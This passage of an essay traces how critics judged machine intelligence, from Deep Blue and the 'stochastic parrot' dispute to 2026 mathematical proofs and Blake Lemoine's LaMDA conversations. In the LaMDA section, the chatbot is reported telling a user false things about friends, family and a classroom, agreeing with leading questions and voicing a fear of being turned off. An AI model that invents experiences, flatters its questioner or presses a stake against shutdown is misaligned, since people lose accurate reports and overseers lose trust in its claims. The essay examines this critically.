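People who knew only these products reasonably expected a chatbot to misunderstand an unusual request or repeat whatever people told it. Both expectations were accurate at the time and became outdated only when a different kind of program replaced the chatbots people remembered.

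### The AI effect

People came to distrust chatbots because they failed, but even programs that succeeded lost standing because of the AI effect, the habit of no longer calling an ability intelligence once a machine has it. The usual description comes from McCorduck, the historian who interviewed Weizenbaum. Daring Fireball (2016) quotes her as saying that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics would say, "That's not thinking."

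Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler expressed the same idea as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." In his *CV*, Tesler noted that people usually misquote him as saying that *artificial* intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet. The misquoted version can come true just because engineers rename a technique once it works, as when reading printed text came to be called "optical character recognition". Tesler was instead describing people who define humanity partly by its unique intelligence, and who therefore conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do isn't intelligence.

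Chess is the standard example. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue, which could calculate 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, writing in *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (1997), said he was "stunned", as he had expected Kasparov to win easily. People had long regarded chess as the most intellectually demanding game, yet many commentators soon decided that the result had little to do with intelligence. IBM encouraged this view by presenting Deep Blue as fundamentally stupid, according to the philosopher Tim van Gelder in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*. Since IBM had no reason to feel hurt by its own computer's win, hurt pride can't fully explain why people dismissed the result.

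On one reading, the critics had treated chess as a test of intelligence, and when a machine passed, they changed the test to avoid the conclusion. The best evidence for this is the timing. A year before the match, the computer scientist Drew McDermott had told his students that machines would not challenge the best players for many years. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, he admitted his mistake and remarked that many people were now rushing to explain that Deep Blue wasn't intelligent. He agreed that it wasn't, but he thought their usual argument was faulty. He wrote that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess because of its method is like denying that an airplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. In MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had chaired the Loebner Prize committee, suggested that people were tempted to insist that Deep Blue's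 searching was entirely unlike Kasparov's because they don't like the idea that their own brains are machines made of protein.

On the other reading, the critics learned something about chess. People had taken skill at chess as a sign of intelligence because they knew of no way to play well without it, and Deep Blue demonstrated a way. Douglas Hofstadter is the best example because he had put his view in print beforehand. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in February 1996, in an earlier match that it went on to lose. The Spokesman-Review quoted Hofstadter's reaction: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He too compared the machine to something that flies without flapping its wings, but he took the comparison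 to show that chess players can bypass deep thought.

Hofstadter's reading fits this case better. His 1979 speculation implied that a world-beating chess program would be good at much else, but Deep Blue was not. He openly gave up a belief that the evidence had refuted. The charge of moving the goalposts fits critics who would reject any method once someone had explained it, since no machine could satisfy them.

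It can be hard to tell which kind of critic someone is. In 1996 Kasparov wrote that he had sensed a new kind of intelligence across the table. Years later he wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, in The New York Review of Books, that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is. By then he had learned more about how the machine worked, but he had also lost to it, and either could explain the change. A critic could remove this doubt by saying beforehand what a machine would have to do, and by which methods, to count as intelligent. McCorduck thought the definition of "thinking" was a social matter, not a scientific one. If so, no chess result could settle whether Deep Blue thought, though the games did show how well it played.

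### The rule of thumb in 2020

Chess and conversation misled people for the same reason. In humans, abilities tend to occur together, so a person who talks sensibly about many subjects usually knows something about them. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, grants that in 1950 open-ended conversation would have seemed very good evidence that a machine could think. Turing chose it because an interrogator can bring almost any field of human activity into a conversation. PARRY, Weintraub's program and Eugene fooled judges who couldn't ask about those fields, didn't ask, or accepted an excuse when the program didn't answer.

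Many experts learned from such cases a rule of thumb that a program that talks well is probably a trick. The evidence for how widely they held it comes from the writing of individual critics, not from a survey. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that he and many others had argued for years that the test measures human gullibility. The linguist Bender still uses the phrase "parlor trick" for both ELIZA and language models.

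The rule was sound for the programs experts had learned it from, because those that talked well did little else well. Wilks and Catizone describe how sharply the ability to reason had separated from the ability to converse by the 1970s. Some programs could reason about a small subject. When a user told one of them to attach a platform to a pump, it could ask where the bolts were, though nobody had mentioned bolts, because it had stored the fact that the job needs them. But these programs had vocabularies of a few dozen words at most, and a single word out of place could make them fail. PARRY had about 6,000 patterns and hardly any knowledge of the world, yet it could keep a conversation going for dozens of turns, and many of its thousands of users refused to believe that it was a computer.

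As long as the programs that talked well were not the ones that could solve problems, an expert could dismiss a fluent program without testing it and almost always be right. This shortcut would fail for a program that could do both. An expert couldn't recognize such a program from its conversational style and would have to give it problems to solve.

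## The stochastic parrot dispute, 2020 to 2026

By 2020 language models wrote fluently and scored well on tests meant to measure understanding, but researchers disagreed about what the scores meant. The linguist Emily Bender argued that no program could learn meaning from text alone, however well it did on such tests. In 2021 she and three co-authors coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance), and the argument spread from specialists to the public.

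### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) set out the original argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They defined form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They wrote this relation as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, which is what a speaker uses the expression to convey. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. They defined a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text. Because such a system receives many expressions but no intents, they concluded that it cannot learn how the two are paired.

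They illustrated this with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. The octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well because its replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B used to praise messages worded like this one, so it answers "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied, because she supplies the meaning of the reply herself, as ELIZA's users did. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, and A would discover the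 deception if she survived.

Gyges's *Polly Wants a Better Argument* calls this reasoning circular. If meaning is defined as involving something outside language, and the training data are all language, then it seems to follow without any evidence that a model can't learn meaning from them. But data can carry information about things they don't contain, as starlight carries information about the gases in a star. Bender and Koller therefore also needed the premise that text holds too little information for a learner to work out what its writers were talking about. They stated this premise, and it could turn out to be false.

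Gyges has a better objection, which is that theirs is only one theory of meaning. Some linguists hold that the way people use a word is at least part of what it means, and a language model has plenty of data on that. Most people learn what "habeas corpus" means from other words rather than from direct experience.

Bender and Koller also considered whether a huge amount of text might be enough. They answered that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that a learner without meaning can only memorize. Such a learner might instead find general rules that work for messages it has never seen.

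They limited their claim, allowing that a system trained on text paired with photographs, or on records of whether a conversation had succeeded, might learn some meaning. When colleagues pointed out that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what output a piece of code should produce for a given input, they agreed that a learner able to recognize and interpret these tests would have "partial grounding". Developers later trained language models in these ways.

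### The 2021 paper

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) dealt mainly with the problems of building ever larger models, including the energy and money that training consumed and the undocumented prejudices in web text. The paper received a great deal of publicity because Timnit Gebru, a co-author, lost her job at Google during a dispute over it. Google called her departure a resignation.

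"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines a language model as a system "for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using information about how likely they are to combine but "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". The authors argued that no one intends anything by a model's text, but readers imagine an intention because they are so used to language that comes from people. In one example, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, answered a question about the leader of a Russian mercenary group with a smooth and detailed military biography. The authors worried that readers would trust such text as if it came from a person.

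"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cited, as evidence that the models did not understand, experiments that removed clues to the answers from the test data. Bender and Koller had already described two such studies of BERT, a Google model from 2018. Niven and Kao had found that BERT was surprisingly good at judging arguments, but its score fell to the level of guessing when they added negated copies of the questions so that particular words no longer gave away the answer. McCoy and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences in which shared wording pointed to the wrong answer, and BERT did worse than guessing on them.

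Both studies show that BERT relied on shortcuts in those tests. A later model might not need the shortcuts, so these results can't support the general statement in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in systems built on language models. The paper relied on the octopus argument for that statement.

### A theory, a forecast and a slogan

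People now use the phrase "stochastic parrot" to state Bender and Koller's theory of meaning, to predict what language models will be unable to do, or simply to dismiss them. The prediction is that a program without meaning must fail at tasks that need understanding, especially new ones. People who use the phrase only to dismiss models may have neither the theory nor the prediction in mind.

The slogan spread quickly. In *LLM?*, Tyson quotes a tweet by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive: "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u." Bender answered this kind of remark in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, saying that people do pick up phrases from one another but reuse them because the phrases mean something to them. In her view, comparing people with models only by their observable output devalues what it is to be human. In these remarks, neither Altman nor Bender makes a claim about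 which problems a model can solve.

The slogan misleads listeners who take it as a forecast. Gyges objects that people who call language models useless parrots lose credibility with anyone who has tried one and make real harms harder to discuss. For example, students can hand in essays written by a model only because the model writes passable essays. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) similarly argues that the phrase described models that only predicted text, and that applying it to today's very different models misinforms the public.

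Even careful discussions can conflate the theory with the forecast. Bender took part in a public debate, described in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*, on a question about large language models (LLMs): "Do LLMs really understand, or are they just mimicking training data?" But a model could lack understanding in Bender's sense and still do much more than mimic.

### Forecasts that later models put to the test

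In an appendix to the octopus paper, Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to complete the phrase "Three plus five equals". In five attempts, it answered seven, six, ten and five, and once drifted into a conversation between fictional characters. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

OpenAI had already described a counterexample when Bender and Koller presented their paper in July 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, released that May, Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3, after seeing some worked examples, solved every two-digit addition problem in their test and about 80 percent of the three-digit ones. To check whether it had memorized the answers, they searched its training data for 2,000 of the three-digit problems and found only 17. Bender and Koller's forecast was wrong, because GPT-3 had trained only to predict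 text and so was a pure language model by their definition.

They could still say that GPT-3 adds numbers without knowing what numbers are. They argued similarly about translation. They wrote that if a model trained on separate texts in two languages, with no translations, came to translate as well as one trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they added that perhaps accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That may be true, but it means that almost no success could count against the theory, which makes it a poor guide to what the next model will do.

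Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2 the hardest problem from their octopus thought experiment, how to fend off a bear with some sticks. Its answer was to punch the bear with one and run to the store. Gyges contrasts this with an example from *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck and colleagues, 2023), in which an early GPT-4 was asked to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. Its answer included laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid and resting the laptop on top. This was sensible advice about physical objects from a model reportedly trained only on text. But it is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller than the arithmetic, because OpenAI had disclosed little about GPT-4's training.

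In August 2020, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published *GPT-3, Bloviator*, a list of the model's failures, in MIT Technology Review. They gave GPT-3 the beginnings of everyday stories to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a cold accidentally pours a spoonful of grape juice into some cranberry juice. GPT-3 wrote that the person drinks it and dies. In another, a lawyer has stained trousers and a clean bathing suit, and GPT-3 wrote that the lawyer decides to wear the bathing suit to court. Marcus and Davis concluded, fairly, that GPT-3 was "not a reliable interpreter of the world".

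In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried several of Marcus and Davis's stories on a newer version of GPT-3 (*My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*), and it continued most of them sensibly. Marcus and Davis had already published the stories, so the model could have trained on them, and it was still easy to invent others that it got wrong. Frontier models now routinely handle such problems, including new ones.

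Marcus had also predicted that larger networks and more data would not cure such failures without explicit symbolic reasoning, in which a program manipulates variables according to rules. This prediction is harder to judge because, as models became larger, developers also trained them in new ways and connected them to tools such as code interpreters, which do manipulate symbols by rule. Marcus has argued that this vindicates him. He may be right about what the models needed, but a reader of the 2020 article would hardly have expected the same line of models to improve so much so soon.

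In June 2022, Hofstadter wrote in The Economist that he and a colleague had asked GPT-3 nonsense questions. It answered that fried eggs have toast and fruit for breakfast, and that the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time in October 2016. Hofstadter took these answers to show that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, soon showed that this conclusion was too strong. When told to answer nonsense questions with "yo be real", GPT-3 picked out nonsense like Hofstadter's and still answered ordinary questions. It could often tell the difference, but it tended to answer nonsense as if it made sense unless told to do otherwise. Later chatbots usually point out the false assumption in such questions without being told to.

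By 2023, a year after the Economist article, Hofstadter had changed his mind. He told an interviewer that he felt as if his "belief systems" were "collapsing" and humanity would soon be left behind. He had thought machines that could rival people were too far off to worry about. He had also long believed that thought depends on loops, and he was astonished that a network passing signals in only one direction could produce the text he was reading. When Deep Blue won a game in 1996, he had decided that chess didn't require thought. Language models instead led him to raise his opinion of machines.

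Douglas Hofstadter still criticized language models' writing after he changed his mind about them. In The Atlantic in July 2023, he complained that an essay GPT-4 had written in his name, about why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, sounded nothing like him. His reversal therefore looks more like a response to evidence than enthusiasm for AI.

### What language researchers believed in 2022

These critics were prominent, but their views did not show what the field as a whole thought. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out. They analyzed answers from 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Respondents said whether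 they agreed with each statement and then guessed what share of their colleagues would.

One statement was that some model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and computing power. Of those who took a side, 51 percent agreed. On average, they had guessed that 49 percent would, so they knew the field was split. For a model also trained on other data, such as images, agreement rose to 67 percent, though a third still disagreed. The rise fits Bender and Koller's view that a link to the world matters.

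The question was about what is possible in principle, not about GPT-3, and the survey deliberately left "understand" undefined, so someone could agree and still think every existing model was a stochastic parrot. Only 36 percent thought text-only tests could measure how well a model understands, so some respondents apparently believed that a model might learn to understand from text even if no written test could confirm it.

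Researchers were much worse at guessing their colleagues' opinions about scale. Only 17 percent agreed that larger versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but the average guess was 47 percent, the biggest error in the survey. Many critics of scaling probably felt outnumbered even though they were in the majority. Half of respondents thought that solving some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as word senses or grammar, and respondents underestimated how common this view was.

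Only about 5 percent of the researchers who qualified answered the survey. Americans were overrepresented, and 37 percent of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter. In the United States, 61 percent of respondents agreed that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31 percent in Europe. Researchers in both places could read about the same models, so memories of old chatbots probably don't explain the gap. The two groups may have learned different ideas about what counts as understanding.

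### Images, checkable answers and a board inside the network

Image input was one of three developments that changed what the dispute was about. Bender and Koller had imagined showing a text-only learner a photograph and asking how many of the dogs in it were jumping. They called this test ridiculous because nothing in the learner's training connected words to pictures. But GPT-4 accepted images when OpenAI announced it in 2023, and Gyges notes that training on both images and text has since become standard for frontier models. A model trained this way has some of the grounding that Bender and Koller asked for.

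Developers also began to train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and a program checks each one using an answer key, unit tests or a proof checker. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. This method rewards a model for being right, whereas predicting text rewards it for writing what a person would probably have written next, even if that is a mistake.

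Gyges argues that such training satisfies Bender and Koller's own condition, since they had accepted unit tests as partial grounding for the meaning of code. That seems correct for code and at least arguable for mathematics. But it doesn't show that the model grasps a speaker's intent in ordinary conversation. Bender and Koller allowed that a system could learn meaning only to the extent that its data represent the speaker's intent, and a unit test represents only what a programmer wants a function to do.

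Researchers also began to find that networks trained only on sequences could represent the things the sequences were about. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, from *Emergent World Representations* (Li and colleagues, 2022). Othello is a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip each other's. The researchers trained a small network to predict the next move in millions of randomly generated games, giving it only lists of squares, without the board or the rules. Nearly every move it predicted was legal. They trained another network without any of the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and it still predicted legal moves in those games, which memorized games can't explain.

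The team then trained a second, small program, called a probe, to read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. The probe identified the contents of more than 98 percent of squares correctly, far more than it could from an untrained network. When the team altered the activity as if one disc had changed color, the network's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board, which showed that it was using this internal board to choose moves.

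Othello-GPT undermines the premise that a learner given only sequences can do no more than memorize them. It is weaker evidence about physical things such as coconuts and rope, because a list of Othello moves determines the board completely, whereas no amount of writing determines exactly what a rope is like. Internal models can also be inaccurate. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a network on taxi routes in Manhattan. It gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by its answers included streets that don't exist, and it did much worse when the researchers forced it to take detours.

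Bender and Koller had already answered findings like Othello-GPT's. They granted that networks capture some aspects of meaning, such as which words are similar, but denied that anything inside a network is meaning, because it has no interpretation of its own. On that view, the researchers, not the network, connect the pattern inside Othello-GPT to a board. This defends their theory but doesn't help forecast what a network can do, since Othello-GPT plays legal moves in games unlike any it has seen whether or not the pattern counts as meaning.

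### The arguments of 2026

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in a Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. The four authors came from fields including philosophy, linguistics and computer science. According to Erika Johnson, who described the comment for their university, they argued that people judge one another's intelligence from behavior and should judge machines the same way. They sorted the evidence into three levels. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the middle requires expert work such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary discoveries. They thought that frontier models had reached the lower two levels, and that few people ever reach the highest.

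Chen and colleagues took the stochastic parrot objection to be that models only recombine patterns from their training data and "therefore must fail on truly new problems", in Johnson's words. Models' behavior can refute that forecast. But someone who holds the theory of meaning behind the objection can accept every result Chen and colleagues mention and still say that the models understand nothing. Another possible reply is that the word "intelligence" was made to describe people, so a test that works for people may measure something else in a machine. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, answered the title question of Chen and colleagues' comment with yes in one sense and no in another.

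Bender objected on different grounds. Chen and colleagues had answered the point that models have no bodies by mentioning the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Bender cited the comment in her lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026) as a recent example of using disabled people's experiences to argue that machines are like people, which she considers dehumanizing. Her moral objection is serious, but it doesn't bear on whether the models can do the work.

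In May 2026 she replied to the broader criticism in a post titled *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*. She wrote that the phrase describes how a language model works, that people had often misapplied it, and that it isn't an empirical hypothesis that experiments could refute. A model that produces a sentence nobody has written before is therefore not a counterexample. The 2021 definition allowed for new text, since a system that stitches old pieces together will often make something new.

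She is right about novelty. ELIZA also typed sentences that nobody had ever written, and rolling dice with words on them could produce new sentences too. But even if the phrase is a description, evidence can show that it is wrong. "Haphazardly" describes how a model's choice of words relates to the task, and "without any reference to meaning" describes what happens inside the model. Othello-GPT is a much smaller network, but it shows that experiments can investigate both.

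Bender herself doesn't always keep to description. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports a lecture in which she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking one a question to consulting a Magic 8 Ball. Taken literally, the remark implies that a model should do no better than guessing on questions it has not seen, but GPT-3 did better than that on arithmetic in 2020. She may have meant only that nothing in a text predictor's training aims at truth, but reinforcement learning on checkable answers undermines that reading too, because it selects directly for correct answers.

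Margaret Mitchell, another author of the 2021 paper, limited the phrase "stochastic parrot" in a way that Bender's critics might accept. In her 2026 post, *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*, she applied it only to language models, not to the larger AI systems that developers build around them. She also explained that "parroting" never meant repeating whole texts word for word. The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio, who calls the phrase an "increasingly contested analogy" in a close reading of the 2021 paper (2026), made a similar distinction. In *on flocks*, he wrote that he was "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for agents, systems that carry out long tasks by calling models repeatedly. He prefers to call them "stochastic flocks".

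Gyges thinks any such boundary leaves defenders with an awkward choice. If "stochastic parrot" covers only systems trained to predict strings, it no longer applies to frontier models. If it also covers frontier models, defenders need a new argument, because Bender and Koller explicitly excluded systems with other kinds of training. This seems right about the octopus argument, but Bender has others. In her February lecture she describes conversation as something people do together. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella asks if it is raining, hears "Yes", and concludes that the other person recommends taking it. The other person answers, "I didn't say that." What "Yes" commits the speaker to depends on both people, not just on the words. If meaning requires a partner who can take responsibility for a remark in this way, training on images or unit tests won't produce meaning.

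### What the proofs add

The mathematics of 2026 is the strongest evidence against the forecast. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's model. Understanding AI reported the result in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

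No training data contained a proof, because none existed. Charitable reading cannot explain the success either. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) held that "coherence is in the eye of the beholder", which is a reasonable worry about small talk or a mercenary's biography. But Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the ones before it, so a sympathetic reader has no gaps to fill. People still had to confirm that the formal statement matched what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and several groups checked independently.

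Alpöge's part in the work makes it harder to say how much of the achievement belongs to the model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes him as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In October, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that worked with less guidance. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and that the model solved or made progress on 372 of them, roughly 9 percent. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (October 2026).

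The model's 9 percent success rate was on research problems, and a program that succeeded only by luck would not produce hundreds of results on them. The model fails often, but it also does things that the forecast ruled out.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong analysis from December 2026, found no evidence that models are good only at searching for odd examples that people had overlooked. Among AI results on the 300 most-discussed open problems, a fifth were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. It also counted 32 of the top 100 problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined.

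These results show that solving a hard new problem in mathematics does not require whatever these models lack. They do not show that Claude means anything by a proof, in Bender and Koller's sense of intending to communicate something to a reader. They also do not refute Bender and Koller's claim about systems trained only on text, because the models have had other kinds of training.

### Which critics were anchored on old systems

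The dates suggest that Bender and Koller had their theory before they saw GPT-2 fail at addition, and used that failure to illustrate the theory rather than to derive it. In their acknowledgments, they trace the paper to a long Twitter discussion that a colleague summarized in 2018, and OpenAI didn't announce GPT-2 until February 2019. They were wrong about arithmetic because they relied on the theory to predict what "any pure LM" could do. They mention ELIZA as evidence of how readily people attribute meaning to a machine, not as a model of how newer programs work.

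One passage in the 2021 paper comes closer to anchoring. It cites a critique of language models by the computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones, who was thinking mainly of programs that predicted each word from about five preceding words or fewer. The authors acknowledge this but say her conclusions "remain apt and relevant", so they do carry a judgment over from an older kind of model to a newer one. This isn't quite the reverse ELIZA effect, because they also describe how the newer models differ and cite experiments on one of them.

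Marcus and Davis tested the leading model of the day, so their verdict wasn't based on an older one. Hofstadter also based his 2022 opinion on a model then in use, and he abandoned that opinion within about a year. Anyone who still quotes the grape juice or fried eggs examples as facts about language models in general is relying on an outdated impression.

Bender holds that meaning requires a relationship between people, and she argues that "artificial intelligence" has never named a coherent set of technologies. Neither view depends on a low estimate of what models can do, so a model's proofs or exam scores could not count against either one. Her remark about the Magic 8 Ball does depend on a low estimate, and it is wrong about current models. But it may come from her theory of meaning rather than from memories of an older program.

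The many people who use "stochastic parrot" only as a slogan are harder to judge. Some are probably thinking of a chatbot they tried years ago, while others have adopted the theory or dislike the companies that make the models. As with Deep Blue's critics, it would help to ask them beforehand what a machine would have to do to change their minds.

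## Experiments on judging a chatbot from a short conversation, 2022 to 2025

Critics such as Bender and Marcus had studied language for decades before they judged language models, but most people judge a chatbot after talking to it for a few minutes or reading someone else's conversation with it. In 2022, researchers began to measure how well people judge chatbots this way. Around the same time, a Google engineer who had been talking to a chatbot for months started a public argument about it.

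### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In the fall of 2021 Blake Lemoine, who worked in Google's Responsible AI organization, began testing whether LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), Google's unreleased system for building chatbots, produced hate speech. When it started to talk about its rights, Lemoine questioned it further and came to believe that it was sentient. Tiku (2022) first reported the story in June 2022 in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, published in The Washington Post. Lemoine told her that if he hadn't known what LaMDA was, he would have taken it for a child of seven or eight "that happens to know physics".

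Two senior people at Google had already looked into Lemoine's claims and dismissed them. Prater (2022) reports in *Google's AI chatbot* that the company put him on leave for breaching confidentiality and had fired him by the end of July. Hardly any expert outside Google took his side. Kahn (2022) wrote in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong.

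Lemoine's main evidence was a long conversation, which he published as *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022). He and a collaborator combined several sessions and edited some of their own questions, but not the answers. In the published version, LaMDA describes loneliness, daily meditation and a deep fear of being turned off. Lemoine says he assumes that LaMDA would like more people at Google to know it is sentient, and asks if that is true. LaMDA replies "Absolutely." A program trained to continue conversations plausibly would tend to agree with such a question whether or not it felt anything, so its agreement is very weak evidence of sentience. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2024) attributes the claims about LaMDA's consciousness to leading questions of this kind.

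Tiku asked LaMDA a more neutral question, whether it ever thought of itself as a person, and it answered that it thought of itself as "an AI-powered dialog agent". Its replies in that first conversation reminded her of Siri or Alexa. Lemoine said that because she had never treated LaMDA like a person, it had assumed she wanted a robot. When she phrased her messages as he advised, the conversation flowed. His explanation may be right, but it undermines his case. If LaMDA claimed to be a person when the questioner expected one and denied it otherwise, its claims reflected the questioner's expectations and revealed little about LaMDA.

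Some of what LaMDA told Lemoine was plainly false. It said that it enjoyed spending time with friends and family, and it had earlier told him about being in a classroom. When Lemoine asked about the classroom story, LaMDA answered that it was trying to empathize, and he went on to other questions. Epstein had made similar allowances for Ivana.

Lemoine asked LaMDA whether ELIZA had been a person, and LaMDA called ELIZA "an impressive feat of programming" that only connected keywords to stored phrases. This was roughly correct, and LaMDA did work differently, but that difference did not show that LaMDA could feel anything. If the comparison influenced Lemoine at all, it made LaMDA look better, the reverse of what happened to the Loebner judges who had tried ELIZA first.

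A ZDNet reviewer read the same conversation and had the opposite reaction, under the headline "Sentient? Google LaMDA feels like a typical chatbot". Nearly all the experts agreed with the reviewer that LaMDA wasn't sentient, but "typical chatbot" was less reliable as a description of the technology. The typical chatbot in 2022 was a scripted assistant, and a reader who put LaMDA in that class would have been badly prepared for ChatGPT, which appeared that November.

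Whether LaMDA was conscious is also a different question from how much it understood or could do. No exam settles the first question, and Lemoine himself wrote, in the version of the document he shared inside Google, that nobody could yet answer it definitively. He told Tiku that he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist. But he also said that LaMDA had "good ideas" about how to unify quantum theory with general relativity, and that it was the best research assistant he had ever had. When Tiku asked it for bold ideas about climate change, it suggested public transportation, eating less meat, buying food in bulk and reusable bags. One answer on another subject doesn't refute Lemoine's claims about its ability, but it suggests that he was reading more into LaMDA's replies than they contained, which would be the ELIZA effect in its strict sense.

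### Two surveys about ChatGPT

In mid-2023 the psychologist Clara Colombatto and the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming asked 300 people in the United States to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience on a scale from 1 (clearly none) to 100. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, 67 percent allowed some possibility of consciousness. Ratings were higher among people who used such tools more often. Using the tools may have persuaded them, or people inclined to see a mind in ChatGPT may enjoy using it more.

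The 67 percent includes everyone who chose 2 or higher, and someone who answers 5 out of 100 may only mean that they can't rule out AI consciousness. The figures don't support a claim as strong as Colombatto's, in a statement from the University of Waterloo, that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality".

In a second survey, reported in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) questioned 410 American adults in July and August 2024. A majority, 57 percent, again rated ChatGPT above the minimum. But the median rating was 6, so half of the respondents put ChatGPT at or very near the bottom of the scale.

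The share who ruled out consciousness was 43 percent, ten points higher than thirteen months before. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large in samples of this size. The second survey also had people take advice from ChatGPT, but those who did this before rating its consciousness gave slightly higher ratings than those who did it afterward, so the extra task is unlikely to explain the change. Language models improved between the surveys, so at least over that period, more capable models did not make people more willing to see them as conscious.

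Respondents also rated ChatGPT on ten abilities, such as planning and reasoning, and ten feelings, such as fear and happiness. It averaged 59 out of 100 for the abilities and 12 for the feelings. Most people evidently saw it as fairly intelligent but almost without feelings. People who use the term "ELIZA effect" loosely tend to blur this distinction.

Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants' answers. It was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the participants' own first answers. When the advice contradicted them, participants switched in 58 percent of cases. Because each question had only two possible answers and the advice was about as accurate as the participants,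 switching was about as likely to correct a wrong answer as to replace a right one, and accuracy hardly changed.

People who rated ChatGPT's intelligence highly followed its advice more, but those who thought it might be conscious did not, and if anything followed it slightly less. Whether participants trusted ChatGPT too much is less clear. A real language model of 2024 would have known nearly all of these populations, so someone who believed the advice came from one had good reason to switch more often than 58 percent of the time. But participants who knew an answer would sometimes have seen that the advice attributed to ChatGPT was wrong, which gave them good reason to trust it less.

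Neither survey involved a conversation. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) summarizes other research in which people judged passages of dialogue from language models. Displays of self-reflection and emotion had more effect on how conscious the model seemed than apparent knowledge did. The same feature raised some people's ratings and lowered others'. That fits the reactions to LaMDA, whose talk of loneliness and meditation moved Lemoine but not the ZDNet reviewer.

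### ELIZA in the Turing test

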